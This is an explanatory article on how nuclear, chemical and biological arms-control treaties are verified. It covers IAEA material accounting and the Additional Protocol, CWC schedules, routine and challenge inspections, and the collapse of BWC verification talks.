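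Plants have lost track of plutonium on this scale. In 2003 Japan disclosed that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at its smaller plant at Tokai after some 25 years of operation. It later cut the figure to 59 kg, mainly by revising its estimates of how much had gone into waste and how much had decayed. In 2005 operators at Britain's Thorp plant discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for months into a sealed cell. The spilled liquid held about 160 kg of plutonium. There is no evidence that anyone stole material from either plant.

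Operators can reduce the error by taking stock more often, which specialists call near-real-time accounting. In one month about 667 kg would pass through the example plant, and a 1% error on that is less than 7 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg would then set off an alarm about 13% of the time, which is ten times better than the yearly test but still poor. The calculation also overstates the method's performance, because it ignores errors in estimating how much material is inside the tanks and pipes at each stocktaking, and that amount does not shrink when stocktaking is more frequent.

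Slow losses are harder to find. If the monthly errors were random, they would partly cancel and add up to about 23 kg after a year instead of 80 kg. But a badly calibrated tank gives an error in the same direction every month, so repeating the measurement does not reduce the error.

Containment improves on material accounting alone because diverted plutonium still has to leave the building. Reprocessing takes place behind thick walls with few openings, which cameras and radiation monitors can cover. But the IAEA ultimately settles doubts about a seal or camera by measuring the material. At a plant where that measurement is uncertain by ten significant quantities, the agency may be unable to resolve a gap in the camera record.

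Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, attributes low expectations partly to the IAEA's founding purpose of promoting nuclear energy, and points out that under the model agreement inspectors must avoid "hampering" a state's economic and technological development. That wording made inspections gentler, but a harsher agreement might have attracted fewer industrial countries without nuclear weapons, which feared that inspectors would put their companies at a disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states offered some of their own plants for inspection partly to calm that fear.

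The statistics strongly support the critics on large reprocessing plants. But very few such plants exist, and most of the facilities that the IAEA inspects hold items that inspectors can count. A government thinking of diverting plutonium would also have to worry about informants and foreign intelligence, not just the yearly balance. The calculation is a strong reason to keep the number of large reprocessing plants small, but it gives little reason to dismiss safeguards at other facilities.

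### How inspectors caught North Korea in 1992

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, on a single occasion in 1990. Weighing the plutonium could not show whether that was true, so inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon to collect dust.

Plutonium-241, one form of plutonium, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. Nearly 5% of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year, so inspectors can tell fairly precisely from the amount of americium in a sample when it was last purified. The North Korean samples pointed to separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had handed over, so there was probably more plutonium and more waste somewhere.

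American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that appeared to store waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see them, using its power of "special inspection", which lets it seek access beyond the usual strategic points when a state's explanations are inadequate. North Korea responded with its notice of withdrawal.

The inspectors exposed a false declaration within months, using a few specks of material from a building they had a right to enter. But laboratory analysis could not establish whether the hidden plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the inspectors needed the waste or a reliable history of the reactor that had produced the plutonium. American intelligence later judged that there might be enough for one or two bombs.

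### What the Additional Protocol adds

Traditional safeguards were designed to detect only one of several routes to a bomb, the diversion of material from declared sites, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Iraq's case showed in 1991 that a country could hide a large nuclear programme while under inspection. The main aim of reform, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), was to detect and get access to undeclared activities. The IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997.

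A state that accepts the protocol has 180 days to make a much wider declaration. It must describe its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, the factories that make key equipment such as centrifuge parts, and its research on producing nuclear fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It must also report exports of specialised equipment. These details let analysts check whether the programme makes sense as a whole. For instance, they would ask why a country makes centrifuge parts if it declares no enrichment plant.

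Inspectors also gain "complementary access", which lets them visit a declared location with 24 hours' notice, or ask to see any building on a site they are already visiting with two hours' notice or less. They can take dust samples, and the IAEA can request samples from places the state has never declared. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* identifies this authority to look for undeclared work as the protocol's main innovation.

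Inspectors' access is limited. The IAEA may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the state can shield commercial secrets during a visit. If a state cannot open an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency some other way. The agency would need its board's approval before sampling the air or water of a whole region.

By 30 June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, 138 of which also had comprehensive agreements (IAEA, 2025). Guinea and Somalia have since joined them (European External Action Service, June 2026). More than 40 states with comprehensive agreements still do not have the protocol in force, including Iran, Brazil and Argentina, which all have enrichment technology. For these states the IAEA can conclude at most that declared material stayed in peaceful use. The latest count of states with the broader conclusion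 is 75, unchanged from 2024, when the IAEA added Morocco.

### What inspectors can still miss

A hidden plant is the most serious thing inspectors can miss. Centrifuge halls can be small and use little electricity, so inspectors usually need a tip before they know where to look. In 2007 Israel bombed a facility under construction in Syria, which has no Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA had not known the facility existed, and later judged that it was very likely a reactor. Foreign intelligence helps the agency with such cases, but it also makes the agency dependent on governments that may have their own reasons for accusing a rival.

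Much of the work on a nuclear weapon involves no nuclear material. A state can test conventional explosives, build electronics and run computer models of a bomb without any of it appearing in its nuclear material accounts. The NPT forbids a non-nuclear state to manufacture a weapon, but its safeguards agreement is about material. Even the Additional Protocol's rules on research cover the making and processing of nuclear fuel, not bomb design. Inspectors can ask questions if such work appears to be connected with nuclear material, but the state often disputes that connection. Material accounting would also fail to detect advice from an AI system.

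Countries with very little nuclear material may sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks. Under the original version, the state sends no initial report and admits no inspectors. A state can qualify with up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, which is one significant quantity. The IAEA's board called the arrangement a weakness in 2005 and replaced it with a stricter text, but each state has to agree to the change. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* counts 15 states still on the old version, and the IAEA reached no conclusion for those 15 that year. Few of them could make a bomb, but Saudi Arabia, which has long planned nuclear power stations, kept an original protocol for years. It was rescinded between July 2024 and June 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

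Three NPT parties had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force in 2024 (DevelopmentAid, *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*, 2025). Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, leaving only Equatorial Guinea without one.

Another exemption covers submarines. The NPT does not ban nuclear propulsion, and the model agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows. The state must promise not to use the material in weapons, and must agree with the IAEA that the exemption will last only while the material is in that use. During that time the usual checks stop. American and British submarines run on highly enriched uranium, and each boat carries many significant quantities. Australia, which plans to acquire submarines from those two countries, and Brazil, which is developing its own, are likely to be the first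 to use the clause. Australia has promised to accept sealed reactors and not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Those promises address most of the worry about Australia, but the next state to use the clause might have enrichment plants and promise less.

Inspectors do not account for most of the world's weapons-usable plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because it belongs to the nuclear-armed states. The five recognised by the NPT choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection, while India, Pakistan and Israel accept safeguards only on particular items, often because a foreign supplier insisted.

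Safeguards are also a check on governments, and inspectors do not guard the material. Each state, including the nuclear-armed ones, is responsible for protecting its own material from theft. The IAEA keeps a database of thefts, smuggling and losses, but states decide whether to report them.

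## How can chemical weapons be verified when the ingredients have ordinary uses?

The IAEA can keep accounts of nuclear material because so little of it exists, but many ingredients of chemical weapons are everyday industrial goods. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and factories now make millions of tonnes of it a year, largely for plastics. The CWC's negotiators could not ban such chemicals without closing much of the chemical industry. They banned certain purposes instead, so they had to work out how inspectors could check what a chemical was for.

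### A ban on purposes

Article II of the CWC applies the general-purpose criterion to toxic chemicals and to their precursors, the chemicals used to make them. A stock is legal only if it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A defence laboratory may keep a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, to test gas masks, but keeping a hundred tonnes would break the treaty even if the stated purpose were the same.

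Under the BWC's version of the rule, an accuser has to prove only that no peaceful purpose justifies the type and quantity held, not what the owner intended. Both treaties cover toxins, which are poisons made by living things.

The rule can cover poisons that a list would miss. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that chemists have made in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. Russia rejects the accusation. Epibatidine is not on any of the CWC's lists, but the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) treats any use of a toxic chemical to kill people as use of a chemical weapon, whatever its source, so the treaty did not need to be amended to cover it.

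A limit on amounts would also have failed, because an assassin needs milligrams of a nerve agent, while an army might want thousands of tonnes of a weaker gas. Any general limit low enough to stop the assassin would outlaw most chemical plants.

The disadvantage of a purpose rule is that governments can disagree about which purposes are acceptable. The CWC allows law enforcement as a purpose but doesn't define it. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. The parties did not declare until 2021 that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. In 2025 the OPCW's Director-General was still urging them to build on that decision.

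### Why a missing tonne proves little

A shortage of plutonium is evidence that something is wrong, because chemical processing can neither make plutonium nor use it up. But a missing tonne of phosgene is normal, because the factory has probably turned it into plastic. To check, an inspector would have to compare the missing tonne with the amount of plastic produced, and the comparison would be inexact because no factory converts its ingredients perfectly. Even an exact match would not rule out a second factory elsewhere making phosgene from ordinary raw materials. The CWC therefore has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. Inspectors have to judge whether a plant's equipment, output and customers fit its declared business.

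Exporting and importing governments often disagree in their records of the chemicals they trade. In 2023, according to the OPCW (2025), 124 states traded about 569,000 tonnes of the bulk industrial chemicals that the treaty monitors. Governments on both sides report these shipments, along with smaller quantities of more sensitive chemicals. Of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies. These usually have innocent causes, such as mixtures that two countries classify differently or cargo that leaves in one year and arrives in the next. The OPCW follows up the discrepancies, but a diverted shipment would be hard to spot among so many innocent ones.

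### The schedules and the thresholds

The CWC has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must report and which sites inspectors may visit. People often mistake them for the list of what the treaty bans, but a chlorine bomb is a chemical weapon even though chlorine is on none of them.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have been made or used as weapons, or that closely resemble such chemicals, and that have almost no peaceful use. It includes sarin, mustard gas and ricin, and the parties added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019. A state may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. One of them, thiodiglycol, is a solvent in inks and a precursor of mustard gas. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals, including phosgene, in bulk.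 Many entries cover whole families of compounds, so the schedules cover more chemicals than they have entries. The *Handbook on Chemicals*, on the site of India's National Authority for the CWC, counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and 2023.

States must also declare many plants that make organic chemicals that aren't on any of the schedules. Some of these plants, particularly those making pesticides or medicines, switch between products and could start making a scheduled chemical. The reporting threshold is lower for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in nerve and blister agents. The thresholds below come from the treaty's Verification Annex, its rulebook for inspectors, and the site counts come from the OPCW.

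| Group | Yearly amount a state must declare | Yearly amount that opens a site to inspection | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Over 100 grams for research and medical laboratories; any amount for protective work | Every declared site | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
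| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

At the 2024 rate, inspecting every site would take about two and a half years for Schedule 1, five and a half for Schedule 2, 37 for Schedule 3 and 32 for the other plants. The long intervals matter most for the other plants, since a factory that can change its products could make something quite different a year after an inspection. But sending more inspectors there would mean fewer visits to the sites that already handle Schedule 2 precursors. Governments were still discussing how to choose sites in both groups in 2024.

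The total number of visits has not recovered from the pandemic. Inspectors made 241 industry visits a year from 2015 to 2019, 82 in 2020 and 200 in 2024. The OPCW plans to return to 241 in 2027, but it warned in March 2026 that travel costs and restrictions might keep it from completing even the smaller number planned for 2026. In November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the parties that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, remained unpaid, and that she had asked every division to pause operations from 1 December (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026)).

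### One inspection, from declaration to report

Suppose a British company uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. That is above the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. The company reports its figures to the UK National Authority, a government office. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) describes the authority's work on declarations, inspections and licences. The authority sends the OPCW a forecast before each year begins and, within 90 days of the year's end, a report on what happened. Of the 102 governments that sent the second document in 2024, 26 missed the deadline.

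The OPCW chooses the plant and gives Britain at least 48 hours' notice. The visit can last up to 96 hours, and the average Schedule 2 inspection in 2024 took 18 inspector-days, or about four or five people working for four days. The company's staff have up to three hours to brief the team on the site and its safety rules. The inspectors then follow the thiodiglycol from the delivery bay through storage to the equipment that consumes it, and look at the waste. They compare delivery notes and production logs with the declaration, and check that all of the chemical is accounted for and that the plant is not making anything on Schedule 1.

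The American Chemical Society describes these routine visits as "cooperative events" for checking what a state has declared. Companies accept them partly because the rules protect trade secrets. If the inspectors want a sample, the plant's staff can take it while they watch, and the inspectors can set their instruments to identify only chemicals relevant to the treaty. Inspectors rarely ask for samples, and took them on six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 and on none in 2021 or 2022.

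Before leaving, the team gives the British officials its preliminary findings in writing. The final report follows within ten days, Britain can add comments, and the Director-General receives the report and any comments within 30 days of the visit. If something remains unexplained, the Director-General asks the government to clear it up. If the government cannot, the Director-General takes the matter to the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing board.

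None of the 200 inspections in 2024 ended with an unresolved uncertainty. Inspectors flagged issues needing further attention in 11 cases and recommended fuller declarations in 108. Three other plants had been declared by mistake and did not qualify for inspection.

As far as the public record shows, no routine industry inspection has ever uncovered a weapons programme. The declared chemical industry is probably clean, but inspections would also find nothing if cheats avoided declared sites, and a government would be careless to make nerve agent in a factory that the OPCW may visit at two days' notice. The inspections may still do some good by making those factories too risky to use. A state that wants a secret arsenal then has to build and staff a separate plant, which costs more and gives foreign intelligence services more to notice.

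### Destroying 72,300 tonnes

Inspectors found it much easier to check the weapons that states declared. By the end of 2024, eight states had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. The others were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Syria and a state that asked the OPCW not to name it, generally thought by outside analysts to be South Korea.

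A new party has 30 days to declare its stockpiles, its production facilities and its plans for destroying them, according to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the CWC. Inspectors then visited each depot, counted the munitions and containers and compared them with the declaration. Seals and repeat visits guarded against anyone removing weapons before destruction. During destruction, inspectors watched the plant around the clock, in person and by camera. They counted each munition as it went in, checked samples to confirm what it contained, and tracked the amount of agent that workers drained and then burned or broke down chemically. They also checked that the empty casings could not be used again. The treaty forbids dumping weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in the open.

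Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, when workers at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munitions. States had withdrawn about 2.9 tonnes for permitted purposes such as protective research, and the OPCW includes that amount in its destruction total. The OPCW has also certified that all 97 declared production facilities were either destroyed (74) or converted to peaceful uses (23). Inspectors still visit some of the converted facilities, including two in Libya in 2024.

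The destruction of 100% of declared chemical weapons stockpiles is the best-documented success of any of the three treaties, because outside inspectors did the counting themselves. That figure covers only what countries declared, however, and Syria's declaration turned out to be incomplete.

The 2023 milestone does not cover old munitions that armies buried or left behind. Japan abandoned large numbers of them in China at the end of the Second World War, and by January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far. Nineteen states have also declared old weapons of their own, mostly left over from the two world wars, and farmers and builders in Europe still dig them up.

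### An inspection that nobody has requested

Routine visits would not reach a hidden plant, so the negotiators gave every party the right to demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The inspected party has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters vote of all its members.

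Under the Verification Annex, the Director-General must send a team as soon as possible. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team lands. It can dispute the boundary of the site for up to 72 hours, while inspectors watch vehicles leaving, and it must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. They then normally have up to 84 hours to inspect the site. The host can cover sensitive equipment and lock away unrelated papers, but it must then try to answer the inspectors' concerns by other means. A few days would be enough to drive away some drums, but removing every chemical trace from a production line is harder.

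No party requested a challenge inspection or the treaty's other emergency procedure, an investigation of alleged use, between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have often accused each other of breaking the CWC, so a lack of suspicion does not explain this.

The threat of a challenge inspection did not deter Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining the convention. It may have deterred some other states, and supporters can argue that the procedure works without being used. But the threat has presumably weakened, because nobody has carried it out in nearly thirty years.

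Governments that suspect a violation also have reasons not to demand an inspection. If the suspect has moved the evidence and inspectors find nothing, the suspect will seem innocent and the accuser's reputation may suffer. To direct inspectors to the right building, the accuser may have to reveal what its spies know. It also risks a request to inspect one of its own military sites.

A dispute over Syria's Shayrat air base is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The United States said that the aircraft behind the sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017 had flown from Shayrat. The Century Foundation reported that Syria and its allies called for inspectors to visit the base, while Washington showed little interest. Russia and Iran proposed a new inspection scheme that would have added Russian members to the team, but the Executive Council voted it down. American officials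 were already confident of their own evidence and had little to gain from a late search of a base that the accused government still controlled.

The most persuasive explanation, at least for recent cases, is that states have found less confrontational ways to get inspectors in. When Syria joined in 2013, the Executive Council allowed inspectors to visit any site that another party had linked to the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. This offered much of what a challenge inspection would have. Since then the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria and Iraq, and teams to Britain, Germany and Ukraine at those governments' request. Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the treaty's procedure to request clarification about Sudan. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible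 (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

These alternatives work best when the chemicals have already hurt someone and the victim's government wants inspectors. They are much weaker against a state that is secretly building a stockpile it has not used. A challenge inspection is the treaty's only way to force a visit to such a state, since the OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves. Each year without a request also makes the first one a bigger political event. Some governments have also neglected to prepare for inspections. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not told the OPCW where a team should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies for inspectors.

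### Large arsenals and small ones

The CWC's inspectors are therefore good at confirming the destruction of weapons that a state has handed over. They also make it difficult to build an arsenal as large as those of the Cold War. Thousands of tonnes of weapons would require factories, a steady supply of precursors, depots, shells and trained troops. Inspectors might not find all of this themselves, but they would have several chances to notice that a declaration made no sense, and intelligence services would have more.

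Inspectors can miss small stocks. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria's former government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). The bombs were discovered only after that government fell, although inspectors had worked on the Syrian programme for more than a decade.

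An assassination takes far less chemical agent than a bomb. The men who attacked the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 carried their Novichok in a perfume bottle, which routine factory inspections could not have found. Inspections would also miss a private group in a rented laboratory, because it would not declare its work or appear on the OPCW's list of sites. Stopping such a group would fall mainly to police and chemical suppliers, who work under national laws that many parties to the CWC have not fully written. If an AI system made a toxic chemical easier for amateurs to produce, the CWC's inspectors would be badly placed to notice.

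## Why does the biological weapons treaty have no inspectors, and could it have them?

The BWC has no inspectors for two reasons, one technical and one political. Chemical inspectors can weigh a factory's chemicals, though they still have to work out what the chemicals are for. A biological inspector would learn much less from weighing. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a government that dislikes inspections for political reasons can always cite the technical ones.

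### What an inspector would look for

Nuclear-style accounting works badly in biology because, as CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) points out, living organisms reproduce and die. In ideal conditions, a bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, so a tiny vial can matter as much as a large one. Laboratories also discard cultures and regrow them all the time, so a missing vial proves little.

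A stockpile of tonnes of anthrax spores would still suggest a weapons programme, since nobody could give a peaceful reason for it. But a government would not need a stockpile. It could keep small cultures and a plant able to grow them, both of which a vaccine maker also has. Toxins are a partial exception because they do not reproduce.

The fermenters, freeze-dryers and filling machines that can make biological weapons also make vaccines, antibiotics and animal feed. Drug makers routinely sterilise their vessels between batches, so a spotless production line is normal and cleaning one takes little time. Genetic tests can detect traces that remain after cleaning, but the bacterium that causes anthrax lives in soil in many countries, so a trace of it may be innocent.

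Defensive research is the hardest case for inspectors, because scientists testing a vaccine or a gas mask need the agent it protects against. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. The US government called both projects defensive, and they probably were, but it would hardly have accepted that explanation from Iran if inspectors had found the same things there.

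Choosing where to look is also difficult. Zakaria and Naik (2025) argue in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, that inspecting only the few laboratories with the highest level of containment (biosafety level 4) would miss too much, because a weapon could come from a less secure laboratory or a network of small ones. They are just as doubtful about lists of dangerous germs, since scientists can now alter apparently harmless organisms to make them deadly.

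### Five true alarms and five hundred false ones

Because violators are rare, inspections face a statistical problem that better instruments only partly solve. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 sites around the world could make a biological weapon and that 10 of them do. Inspectors visit all 10,000, and their visits raise an alarm at half of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones.

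The inspectors would get 5 true alarms (10 × 0.5) and about 500 false ones (9,990 × 0.05), so only about one alarm in a hundred would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 visits to innocent sites.

| Illustrative case | Sites visited | Guilty sites among them | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
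| Visit every site | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | About 500 |
| Revisit every site that raised an alarm | About 505 | 5 | 2.5 | About 25 |
| Visit 20 sites that intelligence agencies suspect | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

The second row is optimistic because it assumes that errors are independent, but an innocent plant with an odd-looking fermenter will look just as odd at the next inspection. In the third row, intelligence has raised the share of guilty sites from one in a thousand to one in four, and about three in four alarms are right. Inspections based on a good tip are therefore far more useful than random ones, although they depend on whoever supplied the tip.

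The harm from 500 false alarms would depend on what each one triggers. Inspectors flagged issues in about the same share of the OPCW's industry visits in 2024, and none of those visits ended with an unresolved uncertainty, so an inspectorate can handle regular doubts if it settles them quietly. At 200 visits a year, inspecting all 10,000 sites would also take 50 years.

### Biopreparat and the visits that stopped

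The Soviet Union, one of the three states that hold the BWC's official records, committed the worst known violation of the treaty. When it ratified the BWC in 1975, it had already set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug business but worked on weapons. The weapons programme, which also included older military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people, according to scientists who left it.

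Outsiders had one strong clue, an anthrax outbreak in April 1979 that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, but it could not get anyone onto the site, and a complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto. American and Russian scientists who studied the outbreak after the Cold War found that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip along the path of the wind that day.

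The cover story collapsed because Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the network. Under British and American pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev's government let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later wrote that the Soviet hosts kept the team out of some areas at Obolensk, near Moscow, where scientists worked on plague. At Koltsovo in Siberia, a technician said the institute was researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted him.

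Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on what became known as the trilateral process. Each could visit the others' non-military biological sites, and visits to military ones would follow once the three had settled the rules.

Western teams returned to Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams toured sites in Britain and the United States. One was a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons, and that Pfizer had since used to make drugs. The visits left American drug companies more wary of foreign inspectors.

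The three governments never agreed on the military sites, and the process had petered out by about 1996. As far as is publicly known, no foreign inspector has entered Russia's main military biological laboratories since.

Both sides of the later argument use this history. Sceptics note that the visits did not settle whether Russia had stopped. Supporters can answer that the 1991 team learned a good deal in a few days despite its hosts' obstruction, because it knew which buildings to ask about and included people who could tell a vaccine plant from an imitation. Visitors without Pasechnik's information would probably have learned less. The visits also continued only while Moscow wanted something from the West. A treaty could at least have required Russia to grant access, though it couldn't have forced Russia to comply if it was determined to refuse.

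### From VEREX to the draft protocol

In 1991 the BWC's parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to find out whether verification was scientifically possible. The experts examined 21 measures. Some needed no visit, such as declarations, satellite images and monitoring of scientific publications. Others would take place on site, such as interviews, audits of records, sampling, and medical examination of staff. In September 1993 the experts reported that some of the measures would help, and that "appropriate and effective verification could reinforce the Convention". According to CBW Events, nobody has examined the science as thoroughly since.

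Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, their high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. A new international organisation would have made short, announced visits to randomly chosen declared sites, helped to clarify declarations, and investigated suspicious outbreaks or facilities at a party's request.

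On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that redrafting would not fix it. The group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. At a review conference that December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year. They then avoided negotiating on verification for two decades.

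### Was the United States right to refuse?

Mahley objected partly to the protocol's limited benefits and partly to its drawbacks. The American government argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, who would leave the illegal work off the declaration. Worse, a series of clean visits could make the cheat appear to be complying with the treaty.

The base-rate example supports the first half of this argument. But the protocol's drafters expected random visits to keep declarations honest and to deny cheating states the use of declared sites, as routine inspections do in the chemical industry. They did not expect the visits to uncover hidden weapons. Biopreparat had hidden among apparently civilian factories, and regular visits would have made that harder. The fear of false reassurance seems weaker, since the United States would have kept spying on suspected programmes whatever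 the inspectors reported.

Mahley said that the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". Visitors to a biodefence laboratory might learn which germs American vaccines could not stop. Visitors to a drug company might learn about a production strain, which can be the company's most valuable asset and which a rival could regrow from a few cells. The United States had the most to lose because it had the largest biotechnology industry and the largest biodefence programme.

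Supporters answered that the draft let the host cover equipment, limit sampling and refuse access to particular rooms if it offered other evidence. Experience under the CWC gives them some support. Governments already admit OPCW inspectors to the laboratories where they make small amounts of nerve agent for defensive research, and chemical companies have tolerated inspections since 1997. The comparison is imperfect because a visitor could grow a stolen microbe from a tiny trace, which is impossible with a chemical. Trial visits could help settle the question, and in 2025 several delegations suggested repeating the practice inspections that governments had run in the 1990s.

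The United States was only partly to blame for the protocol's failure. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador who took part in the last stages of the talks, has recalled that the parties still disagreed on "many fundamental issues". Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls, and Western governments refused. The protocol might have failed even with American support, but the American refusal ended the talks, and the United States offered no alternative that included inspectors.

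### Inspections that build confidence

Zakaria and Naik make a more modest case for inspections, which doesn't depend on proving that a country has no biological weapons. They define verification as a process for judging compliance, and want it to reassure governments, deter cheating and provide a way to investigate suspected violations. Instead of judging states "compliant" or "not compliant", they would use a scale from full compliance to deliberate violation, with states still building up their laws and controls in between. A state could appeal against its grade. Inspectors would compare a country's declarations with its health reports to the World Health Organization and its reports to the UN on keeping weapons from terrorists.

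Many countries have weak biosecurity because they are poor, and a grade on the scale that led to technical help would be more useful to them than an accusation. The scale is less suited to the hard cases. The paper's list of possible warning signs includes unusual outbreaks, a sudden burden on hospitals, new medical countermeasures and the breakdown of supply chains. Covid-19 produced all of these in most countries at once. Used one at a time, such indicators would generate about as many false alarms as in the example above, though several of them combined with odd purchases by a military laboratory might be useful evidence. Governments would also still have to decide whether to place a country such as Russia at the bottom of the scale.

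Even if they caught no one, routine visits could also improve the information that governments collect about themselves. Officials tend to let their lists of laboratories go out of date unless they expect a visitor. The improvement would be hard to measure, however, and CBW Events notes that verification differs from spending on aid projects in this respect, because doubling the budget does not double the confidence that governments gain.

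### What exists instead

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations called confidence-building measures, and they first did so in 1987. The declarations cover topics such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work. The parties last revised the forms in 2011. The support unit collects the forms but nobody checks them, and each government decides whether to make its own public.

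| Year | Declarations received |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025, up to 9 December | 117 |

The 2025 figure was a record for the sixth year in a row, but it was only 62% of the 189 parties. Some governments regard the declarations as voluntary, while others say that a politically binding promise carries some duty to take part. Bhutan's delegate told a meeting in August 2025 that small states mostly lack staff, not willingness. Japan has promoted a gradual approach in which a government starts with the forms it can fill in.

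More detail would make the declarations more useful, but fewer governments would probably send them. The delegates broadly agree that the forms were never meant for judging compliance. Even a truthful declaration doesn't prove compliance by itself, and a government faces no penalty for a false one unless somebody else can expose it. The forms can still establish a baseline. If a government builds a large laboratory that isn't in its declaration, other governments can ask about that laboratory.

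The BWC's small support unit would struggle to do more than gather the forms. In 2025, the UN, which hosts the unit, estimated that a new working group on verification would cost about $600,000 a year for 20 days of meetings. That was about 30% of the BWC's annual budget, implying a total of around $2 million. At one session that December, an intern edited the draft live as diplomats from dozens of countries negotiated it.

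### The Working Group, 2022 to 2026

The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda. It created a Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the BWC in seven areas, from scientific cooperation to compliance, and gave it 60 days of substantive talks over four years. The group decides by consensus. The conference hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force.

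It missed that date. In December 2024 Russia blocked a proposal for a special conference to adopt two of the less disputed ideas, a body to advise on science and another to organise technical aid. In December 2025 the delegates reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft in five days. The parties' annual meeting, which followed, opened and closed on the same day because Russia objected to the rules for observers, as it had in the two previous years.

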